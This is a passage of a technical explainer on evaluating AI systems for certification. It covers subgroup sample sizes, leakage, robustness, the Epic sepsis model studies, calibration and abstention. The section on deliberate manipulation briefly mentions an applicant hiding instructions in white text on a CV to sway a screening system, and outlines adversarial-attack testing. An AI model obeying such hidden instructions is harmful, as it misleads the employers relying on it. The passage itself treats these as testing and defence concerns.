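The same dataset can be large enough for one measure and too small for another. Watson and colleagues looked at a study of 1,465 lung cancer patients in which a program predicted a genetic mutation from images of tissue. About 6% of the patients, or around 90, had Asian ancestry, and perhaps 22 of them had the mutation. This sample was large enough to show equivalence for patients without the mutation, but not for those with it.

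Stratified sampling greatly reduces the number of people needed. If the developer in the earlier example sampled only from the smaller group, the test would need about 2,800 people instead of 28,000. If hospital records already show who has the condition, the developer could draw 139 of those patients at random. But the records might leave out mild or undiagnosed cases, which are often the ones a program misses. The developer also couldn't calculate the positive predictive value directly from such a sample, because it depends on how common the condition is.

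### Estimating results for very small groups

Combining traits quickly produces groups too small to test separately. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

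A high score on a small group can mean very little. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* reports 100% accuracy for patients aged 40 or over, but there were only four of them. A model that was right 47% of the time would get all four right about one time in twenty. The researchers drew no conclusion about fairness from this result.

Herlihy and colleagues get better estimates for small groups by using information from related ones. They fit a statistical model that predicts a group's result from its traits, such as being female, over 80 and Hispanic, and combinations of those traits. A penalty keeps each effect small unless the data support a larger one. A large group's estimate stays close to its own score, while the estimate for a group of only six moves towards the result predicted from larger groups that share its traits.

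This adds some bias but greatly reduces random error. In tests on two public datasets and several partly artificial ones, the method was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups. *SureMap* (2024) describes another such method, which did even better on two datasets, one of diabetes patients and one from a census. On a third dataset, of speech recordings, it did about as well as an older technique.

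The gains depend on small groups resembling the larger groups related to them. In the earlier example, where the system did worse for older women and younger men, a model that considered sex and age separately would predict 80% for all four groups and miss the problem. Herlihy and colleagues include combined effects, so their model can find such a pattern, but when a group has very few people, the penalty will tend to hide it. These estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but they are weak proof that a small group meets its minimum, since most of the evidence comes from people outside the group.

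### Testing many groups at once

An inadequate system can pass a test at the 5% level by luck, and the risk grows with the number of tests. If a system only just fails its minimum in ten groups, the chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the ten groups would have to pass at 0.5%.

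Whether the developer needs to correct for multiple tests depends on what a pass allows. If the developer may sell the system for whichever groups pass, a correction is necessary because ten tests give ten chances to pass by luck. Repeated attempts also require a correction. A developer who retests an inadequate system on fresh data has up to a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tries, so the file should record every attempt.

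No correction for multiple tests is needed if the system must pass in every group to be approved. If it truly fails for people over 70, it can be approved only by passing that group's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other groups there are. Watson and colleagues use the same logic in their equivalence test, which has one test for each end of the margin. The system must pass both, so each can use the full 5%. Schweighofer and colleagues instead want the overall error rate controlled across all the minimum requirements. If every requirement is mandatory, separate tests at 5% already keep the risk of a wrong approval to 5%, and a Bonferroni correction would make good systems harder to approve.

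A good system can easily fail a rule that requires it to pass in every group. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, notes that the chance of passing in every group falls as the number of groups grows. If a system deserves to pass in ten groups and each test has 80% power, it will pass all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), assuming the tests are independent. Tests on overlapping groups, such as women and people over 70, are not independent, so the real figure would usually be somewhat higher.

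To get the overall chance back to 80%, each of the ten tests would need a power of about 98%, which takes roughly 2.2 times as many cases per group. Developers therefore have an incentive to define fewer groups, or to merge small ones until a gap disappears in the average. This would be harder if someone else reviewed the list of groups before testing.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so serious that the acceptable rate is tiny, and a test may not produce a single one. Zero failures doesn't mean a zero failure rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

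(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 cases without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

American drivers are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does better, its developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 500 cars, each covering 60,000 miles a year, would take ten years to drive that far. A single fatal crash in that time would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles, even if the car were much safer than a human driver. The calculation holds only if the system stays the same throughout, and developers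 update their software often.

For a claim about a group, only encounters with that group count. To show that a car fails to detect fewer than 1 in 1,000 wheelchair users, a developer needs 3,000 encounters with them and no failures. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the car would have to encounter three million pedestrians in ordinary driving to reach that number. Staged encounters on a test track would be much quicker, but they are evidence about real streets only to the extent that they resemble encounters there.

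### When test cases leak into training

All these calculations assume that the system has never seen the test cases. If information about them reaches the model during development, which is called data leakage, the score is too high, and a bigger test only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2017, in which Rajpurkar and others built a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The dataset contained 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. In the first version, the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and the rest to validation. Many patients had several X-rays, so the same people appeared in both sets, and the model could recognise features of a patient instead of signs of disease. For a validation image from someone with four X-rays, the chance that at least one of the other three was in the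 training set is 1 − 0.2³, or over 99%. Later versions kept all of a patient's images in the same set, and the model performed worse.

Leakage can also occur without repeated patients. If recordings of one bird species are in a compressed format and those of another are not, a model can learn to tell the formats apart instead of the songs. Developers sometimes include the test cases when they choose variables or rescale the data. In forecasting, a random split lets the model train on events that happened after those it is meant to predict. Information can also leak through people, and Nessler and colleagues regard a test as invalid if the engineers who designed the model knew anything about the test cases.

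To prevent this, developers should set aside the test data before doing anything else, splitting the dataset by person rather than by image. In the Graz dataset, all eleven versions of a photograph would have to stay on the same side of the split, since a model trained on a face in normal light has an unfair advantage when tested on the same face in the dark.

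## Testing robustness to changed conditions

A test on a large sample shows how a system performs on cases like those in the sample. In use, lenses get dirty, hospitals buy new scanners, and some people try to fool the program. A developer has to answer four separate questions about such changes, because a system can do well on one and badly on another:

- How much worse do its answers get when the input is poor, for example blurred, noisy, dark or incomplete?
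- Does it still work at another site, with other equipment or other people?
- Can someone make it fail on purpose?
- Can it tell when an input lies outside its application domain, so that it can refuse to answer?

### Poor inputs

A developer usually tests how a system handles poor inputs by degrading the inputs in steps and recording the accuracy at each step. The steps should be based on conditions measured where the system will be used. For a camera that reads faces in a hospital corridor, the developer could log the light level for a few weeks whenever someone walks past. Suppose it is 200 lux for a typical passer-by, but below 60 lux for one in twenty and below 15 lux for one in a hundred. The developer could then test at 200, 60 and 15 lux, set a minimum accuracy for each, and have the system give no answer below 15 lux. Without such measurements, a result like the rebuilt EmoPy's 54.89%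 on blurred images is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often the webcam would produce that much blur.

Filtering existing photographs takes less work than taking new ones in bad conditions, but it can make the test too easy. A filter that makes a photograph four times darker also makes its noise four times weaker, so a face stands out about as clearly as before. Many programs also adjust the brightness of every image first, which undoes the change. In a real corridor with a quarter of the light, the noise falls only by about half, so the face stands out half as clearly. The camera may also keep its shutter open longer, which blurs anyone who is moving.

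If the developer used the same filter to darken training images, the system may also have learned to handle the filter rather than real darkness. To check, the developer could photograph a few hundred people in both good and poor light, darken the well-lit photographs with the filter, and compare the system's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the photographs taken in poor light. If the two figures are close, the rest of the test can use filtered images.

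Deleting values at random from complete records is a poor test of how a system handles missing data, because doctors order blood tests mainly for patients who worry them. Results also depend on how the software fills in missing values. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They treated a missing entry for oxygen supply as "room air". That is right for most patients, but if a nurse forgets to record that a very ill patient is on oxygen, the patient will look healthier than they are. A developer could delete this entry from the records of patients known to be on oxygen and count how many warnings disappear.

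### Moving to another site

An external validation tests the system at an institution that supplied none of the training data. For example, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a model from Duke Health, a university hospital system, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. The test sites should differ from the original in ways that matter for the intended use, such as equipment, patients and routines. Testing at three similar teaching hospitals would technically meet the FDA's suggestion of three sites but reveal little about how the system would perform in a rural clinic.

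Testing on later data from the same site can reveal changes over time, such as a new laboratory machine or treatment. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. The model's weekly results did not decline. But new data can be harder even when researchers carefully repeat the original collection procedure. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that image classifiers lose accuracy on newer photographs collected in the same way as the old ones.

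Before the correct answers at a new site are known, the developer can still check whether its inputs differ from those at the original site. Schweighofer and colleagues use a neural network to reduce each input to a short list of numbers, then compare the two sites' numbers with statistical tests, corrected for the number of tests. A difference isn't always harmful. If the new site differs only in having more older patients, and the system meets its minimum for older patients, the system may still be good enough.

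Finding no difference between the inputs at two sites doesn't prove that a system is safe to use at both, because the same input can mean different things. If one hospital orders a blood test for every patient and another orders it only for the sickest, the same entry in a record indicates different risks. Checking for this problem requires testing the system on cases from the new site for which the correct answers are known.

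### Two versions of a sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Researchers usually rate such models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. Results differed between hospitals far more than chance could explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing,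 to 0.83.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. A researcher quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by recognising patients doctors were already treating.

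Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals adapt to their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems after the new version went live. The model scored every patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers ignored scores from after the patient met a clinical definition of sepsis. For each site, they picked the cut-off score that would catch 60% of the cases:

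| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

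The new version did better than the old one at every site, and about as well as Epic's own tests had suggested (0.83 to 0.86) or better. The cut-offs matter more to a hospital deciding whether to use it. A cut-off of 14 in Michigan caught as large a share of cases as a cut-off of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more patients than it expected. The researchers chose each cut-off from the results, but in a certification test it should be set beforehand.

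The last row of the table concerns data the researchers excluded on Epic's advice. They discarded scores from the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet, and left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour. If a hospital counts the patients left out as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to about 42% (0.6 × 0.699) in Michigan and to 54% at Emory.

The alerts were live during the test, which may have raised the model's score. The definition of sepsis depended partly on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. The overall rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level, so the effect was probably small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, by running the same version of the model on 198,494 encounters without showing doctors the scores.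 The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. With the same definition that Wong and colleagues used, the AUROC at Mass General Brigham was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily give most of those patients a low score. Patient mix probably explains some of the difference between Cleveland, where half the patients stayed less than about five hours, and Michigan, where the typical stay was several times longer.

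Because each health system adapts the second version to its own records, no single external validation can cover all the resulting models. A certificate would in effect approve a method for making models, and every hospital would still need to test its own model.

### Fairness at a new site

A model with similar error rates across demographic groups at one hospital may have unequal error rates at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained models to detect disease in medical images, mainly chest X-rays, and used several methods to shrink the differences between groups. The methods worked on images from the same source as the training data, but the models that were fairest on those images were often not the fairest on images from other hospitals. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographic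 traits tended to be fairer at the other hospitals.

Later work has also found gaps across sites. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared large general-purpose imaging models with radiologists on X-rays from five datasets. The models missed disease more often in marginalised groups, and the problem was worse for some people in more than one such group, such as Black women.

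The performance gap between groups can change with the definition of the outcome, even when the patients stay the same. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's AUROC was higher for Black patients than for white patients under all three definitions of sepsis, by three to five points depending on the definition. At the four sites in the other study, Wong and colleagues found that results for a group were closely associated with how common sepsis was in that group. Hospitals where groups' sepsis rates differ from those at the study sites should therefore expect different gaps.

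Combining sites can also create an apparent gap in performance between groups. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 92% of encounters with Black patients took place at Emory or MetroHealth, the two sites where the model did best, compared with 54% of encounters with white patients. Even if the model had worked equally well for both groups within every hospital, averaging the hospitals' AUROCs, weighted by where each group's patients were treated, would give about 0.90 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing each site separately.

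The FDA warns that when different patient groups tend to come from different sites, a model may learn a pattern specific to the site during training and then perform worse for some patients. The developer can detect this problem only by comparing groups within each site.

### Testing groups and conditions together

The usual test report gives one list of results by group and another by condition. Suppose a program checks photographs of wounds for infection, and its accuracy must exceed 80%. The developer tests the same number of patients in each combination of skin tone and light:

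| | Daylight | Indoor light | Dim light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 93% | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Medium skin | 92% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Dark skin | 94% | 85% | **64%** | 81% |
| Average | 93% | 89% | 81% | 87.7% |

Patients with dark skin who take the photograph in dim light get a wrong answer more than a third of the time, even though every skin tone and every kind of light passes when assessed separately. If the developer had tested only in daylight, patients with dark skin would have had the best result of any group. A plausible cause is that dark skin reflects less light, so the camera captures very little when the lighting is already dim.

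Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because it requires so many test cases. If the program's true accuracy in a cell is 87%, the developer needs about 180 patients in that cell to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy exceeds 80%. These nine cells would therefore require roughly 1,600 patients. Crossing the 30 groups in the Graz tests with the researchers' eight kinds of alteration would make 240 cells and require about 43,000 different faces.

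A developer can save effort by first testing all the combinations on small samples, then collecting more cases wherever results look poor or there is reason to expect trouble. Darkness combined with skin tone warrants more cases, as does background noise combined with hearing aid use for a voice system. As with clusters found by a search, the final figure for a suspicious combination should come from new cases.

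### Deliberate manipulation

Some people gain when an AI system gives a wrong answer. A fraudster may want a face recognition gate to accept a stranger, and a job applicant can hide instructions to a screening system in white text on a CV. Hardly anyone would gain from fooling a sepsis model, so its developer can reasonably spend more effort testing how it handles missing blood tests than how it handles deliberate attacks.

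In an attack-based test, the tester plays the attacker. For an input x with the correct answer y, the tester searches for a small change δ that makes the system f as wrong as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε

Here L measures the error, and ε limits how large the change may be. For images, testers often let each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, which people hardly notice. The test result is the system's accuracy after the attack.

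This figure can only overstate the model's robustness, since a better attack might find failures that this one missed. Schweighofer and colleagues report that defences still struggle against attackers who know the model and design the attack around the defence. Keeping the model secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attack prepared on one model often works on another trained for the same task. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors therefore ask which attacks are possible, which defences are feasible, how well the model withstands current attacks, and how much any defence the developer has added helps.

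A formal guarantee rules out every attack up to a certain size, including ones nobody has invented. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, can provide this guarantee for large neural networks. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up.

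If an attacker shifts the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but most of it still overlaps with the old one. The two probabilities can therefore change only so much. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, and on that scale the leading answer can lose at most r/σ while the runner-up gains at most r/σ. The answer can't change until the two meet:

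Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ

Solving for r gives the radius within which the answer is guaranteed to stay the same:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. In practice, the tester has to estimate p_A from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident only that p_A is at least about 0.883, which reduces the radius to just under 0.60.

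The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In a grey image of 48 by 48 pixels, the size used in FER-2013, a radius of 0.64 allows every pixel to change by 0.64/48, or about 3 of 255 brightness steps. Raising every pixel by a tenth of the full brightness range gives a distance of 0.1 × 48 = 4.8, more than seven times the radius. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover changes such as switching on a lamp, turning the head, wearing glasses or using a different camera.

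Randomized smoothing guarantees only that the answer stays the same when the input changes within a certain radius, so a wrong answer can have a large radius. The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, which needs many runs per decision and is often less accurate because of the added noise. It doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. To make the guarantee useful as evidence, a developer should report, for each group, the share of test cases that the smoothed system gets right and keeps right up to a stated radius.

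For most high-stakes uses, testing a system against attacks that people could really carry out is more informative than a guarantee that it withstands small numerical changes to its input. Such a guarantee is most useful where an attacker can make those changes directly, for instance by sending the system a digital file.

### Inputs the system should refuse

A system trained on adult chest X-rays will usually give an answer for a child's X-ray, or even for a photograph of a dog. A detector for out-of-domain inputs is supposed to catch these before the system answers. Some detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty. Others estimate how common such an input would be in the domain, measure its distance from the training examples, or compress and rebuild it to see how much error results, since unfamiliar inputs tend to be rebuilt less accurately.

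Schweighofer and colleagues ask developers to describe the kinds of unsuitable input they expect and collect test cases of each. The developer sets the threshold of a detector for such input on one set of data, measures its performance on another, and states what happens after a refusal. Results depend heavily on the cases chosen, since almost any detector of unsuitable X-rays would do well on photographs of dogs, while X-rays of 15-year-olds would be a much harder test.

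Suppose 1% of inputs are unsuitable, and the detector catches 95% of them but also refuses 2% of suitable ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly refuses 95, wrongly refuses 198, and lets 5 unsuitable ones through. About two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes.

Those mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Under the formal definition Schweighofer and colleagues use, an input is out of domain if its probability is below a threshold. The face of someone over 70 could meet that definition if the dataset contains few older people, even though the system is supposed to serve them. Developers should therefore report wrongful refusals by group. Otherwise, a system could reach its minimum accuracy for older people by turning most of them away.

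### Changes of wording, language and dialect

People can phrase the same request to a language model in many ways. Testers therefore reword each test case without changing its meaning and check whether the decision changes. They should first run the original wording several times, since some models give different answers to identical prompts.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested how four language models responded when patients' messages were altered but the medical facts stayed the same. The alterations included typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain phrasing, dramatic language, and changed or removed references to gender. The models judged, among other things, whether the patient could manage at home. The nine kinds of alteration increased advice to manage at home by about 7 to 9%. They also affected women and men differently, so a test on neatly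 written messages would have missed a fairness problem as well as a loss of accuracy.

Dialect can have a similar effect. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on more than 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic and programming that speakers of African American English had rewritten in their dialect. Almost all the models did significantly worse on the rewritten versions. Differences between languages can be larger still. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same exam questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between widely used languages and those with little training text.

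Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested in these studies, so the figures are no guide to a system on sale now, and a developer has to repeat the tests on the actual product. Machine-translating English test cases has the same weakness as darkening photographs with a filter, because real speakers make different mistakes, mix languages and describe symptoms in their own way. For a medical chatbot in Nairobi, a few hundred messages from Swahili-speaking patients would be better evidence than thousands of translated ones.

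### What robustness auditors lack

Even when a developer has run all these tests, an auditor may struggle to judge them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, sets out 43 requirements for a robustness audit, and reports how 128 practitioners rated them.

Robustness results are hard to compare because studies use different disturbances, severities, measures and pass marks. Auditors have little practical guidance on choosing among them. Definitions of robustness also vary. Schweighofer and colleagues define it as holding up under departures from the application domain, which differs from the Fraunhofer catalogue's definition. Owotogbe and colleagues want every audit to state a specific claim, such as a minimum accuracy at a stated level of noise, and to limit its conclusion to that claim.

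Limited access is another obstacle. An auditor who can only send inputs and read the answers can measure accuracy under noise, but can't run attacks that need the model's internal values or check whether test images were also in the training data. The auditor should report what they couldn't inspect and how that limits the conclusion.

The practitioners also pointed out that the list didn't cover outside components, which led to a 44th requirement. Many products depend on another company's model or cloud service, and that company may change it without the auditor knowing. For example, a hospital chatbot could be running on a different model a month after passing every test.

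The listed requirements received 81% positive ratings, but this is weak evidence that they work. It is easy to agree that an audit should check data quality, and 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit or tested whether two auditors using them on the same system would reach the same verdict.

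## Calibration, consistency and abstention

Accuracy and error rates are averages over many cases, but a doctor or loan officer acts on one output at a time. If a program is right for 90% of patients, the doctor still needs to know whether a particular patient is likely to be among the other 10%. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which helps only if the score is correct. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore require developers to test their method of estimating uncertainty and to have a fallback procedure for highly uncertain cases.

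### Checking the stated confidence

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To check this, a tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| Average confidence | Cases | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
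|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each band's share of the cases:

ECE = 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 points

The system's average confidence is 83.5% and its overall accuracy is 78%, a gap of 5.5 points. This gap understates the system's miscalibration because underconfidence in the lowest band partly cancels overconfidence in the other two. The expected calibration error (ECE) can be larger than this gap but never smaller.

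A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a system useful. If 20% of patients are ill, a program that assigns every patient a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor identify who is ill. Measuring ECE reliably also takes a fair amount of data. With only 20 cases in a confidence band, a perfectly calibrated system with 80% confidence would show an average gap of about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy by chance.

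### EmoPy's confidence figures

Autischer and colleagues reported two measures of certainty for the emotion recognition system: average confidence and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Entropy is zero if one answer gets all the probability, and ln(4), or about 1.386, if four answers get 25% each. The rebuilt original model had an entropy of 1.38 and a confidence of 27%, so its probabilities were close to uniform. Yet it was right about 54% of the time, so it was underconfident by about 27 points.

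The training method may explain much of this. The model was trained with a loss function called cosine proximity, which depends on the relative sizes of the four outputs but not on their overall size. Softmax, the usual function for turning outputs into probabilities, does depend on their overall size. If the leading emotion's output is 0.1 above each of the other three, softmax gives it a probability of e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 3), or 27%. A developer could double that to 54% by multiplying all four outputs by 12.6, but the same emotion would still come first, so the model's answers would be no more accurate.

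The researchers counted the new model's rise in confidence to 78.7% and fall in entropy to 0.53 as evidence of reliability. But a model that gave every answer 100% confidence would do even better on both measures, however often it was wrong.

If the 78.7% average confidence covers all the test images, the new model is overconfident, since its accuracy on them was 68.19%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 10.5 points. But the researchers didn't say which images the figure covers. It may come from the training images, where the model's accuracy was almost the same (78.75%). It may also cover only correct answers, in which case the average for all answers would probably be lower and could even match the accuracy. Reporting the ECE would have settled the matter, but the researchers did not do so.

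They also did not report the model's confidence by age. If the model was as confident about the faces of people over 70 as about the rest, its confidence for that group exceeded its accuracy by 33 points.

### Calibration within groups

A system can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated for a group. Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit, and 1,000 patients score 30%. As expected, 300 of them have a bad outcome, but the rate is 26% in group A (208 of 800 patients) and 46% in group B (92 of 200). A doctor who relies on the score will underestimate the risk for group B. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) says that developers rarely check calibration for the whole population, let alone within groups.

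Checking a few large groups leaves the combinations untested. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and others introduced in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, for every group in a large collection at once. The groups may overlap, so the collection could include women, people over 70, and women over 70. (When base rates differ, equal calibration still generally rules out equal error rates.)

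The guarantee covers only averages over groups in the collection. Within a group, predicted risks can still be too high for some people and too low for others. Small groups may also get little protection, because some definitions weight each group's error by its size.

Multicalibration can take much more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed to learn a score with error ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Reducing the error from 10 points to 2 would take about 125 times as many cases, compared with 25 times for ordinary calibration. This difference arises when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks; with a fixed list of groups, the rate stays at 1/ε².

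Even a fixed list of groups can require a lot of test data. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) explains that the tester needs enough cases in every combination of group and confidence band. The 30 groups in the Graz tests and ten confidence bands would make 300 combinations. Measuring accuracy to within 5 points takes up to 385 cases in each combination, so a full check could require about 115,000 different faces.

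Computing time also becomes a problem for very large collections of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating the error of a finished score can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated one, so an outside assessor could have a harder job than the developer. For certification, a short list of groups that the assessor can check one by one seems more useful than a claim about every conceivable group.

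### Letting the system decline

A developer can use the system's confidence to decide which cases it should pass to a person. The share of cases the system still decides is its coverage. In the table of 1,000 cases, the system is right 78% of the time at full coverage. If it passes on the lowest confidence band, coverage falls to 80% and accuracy rises to 81.25%. If it decides only the top band, coverage is 50% and accuracy is 85%.

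This trade-off can be much worse for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models declined more cases, but the groups with the lowest accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

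Abstention can lower a group's accuracy if the system is confident when it is wrong. Suppose a system is right for 60 of 100 people in a group and then declines the 40 cases it is least sure of. If it would have been right in 30 of those cases, it is right in only 30 of the 60 it still answers, and accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

Jones and colleagues describe how a model can be confidently wrong about chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

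The researchers largely avoided the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for all groups before adding abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels for the training data, which developers often lack. Others have since designed rules that balance abstentions across groups. However, *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, and that abstention based on confidence can still affect small subgroups disproportionately. It also notes that a system that has to decide every case can't always meet some fairness criteria, such as equal error rates, which is an argument for abstention.

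People whose cases the system declines to decide may also wait longer or face a less consistent decision. Sargeant and colleagues discuss loan applicants from groups with little credit history in the data. A lender would send these applicants to manual review more often than equally creditworthy applicants from other groups, which could be unlawful discrimination under British law. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the loan officer the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, though they leave open whether this leads to better decisions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) mentions the risk that an institution could deliberately abstain on people it would rather not serve.

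Developers should report, for each group, the share of cases the system decides (its coverage), the accuracy of those decisions, and the accuracy of all final decisions, including those people make when the system abstains. For example, a system might be right in 95% of the cases it decides in both groups, but decide 90% of cases in group A and only 60% in group B. If people decide the rest with 80% accuracy, final accuracy is 93.5% for group A and 89% for group B.

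### Showing several possible answers

A system can give a person a list of likely answers instead of declining to answer. Conformal prediction makes these lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The developer first runs the model on cases that have known answers and that the model did not train on. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did, for example one minus the probability it assigned to the right answer. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the system then lists every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A face rated 55% angry, 30% afraid, 10% surprised and 5% calm would produce the list "angry, afraid".

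This works with any model, though a poor one will produce long lists. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the 99, so it can fail when the model is moved to another hospital. The 90% is also an average over everyone, so the lists can contain the right answer much less often for a small group.

An obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group gets 90% coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised trials with 600 people that tested how this affects decisions. Participants guessed people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some saw no list of possible answers, while others saw lists made with one threshold for everyone, separate thresholds by group, or another method.

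The table compares the two kinds of threshold. The benefit ratio is the improvement in the odds of a right answer for the group the lists helped most, divided by the improvement for the group they helped least. A ratio of 1 means an equal benefit.

| Task | Benefit ratio, one threshold | Benefit ratio, separate thresholds | Difference in average list length, one threshold | Difference in average list length, separate thresholds |
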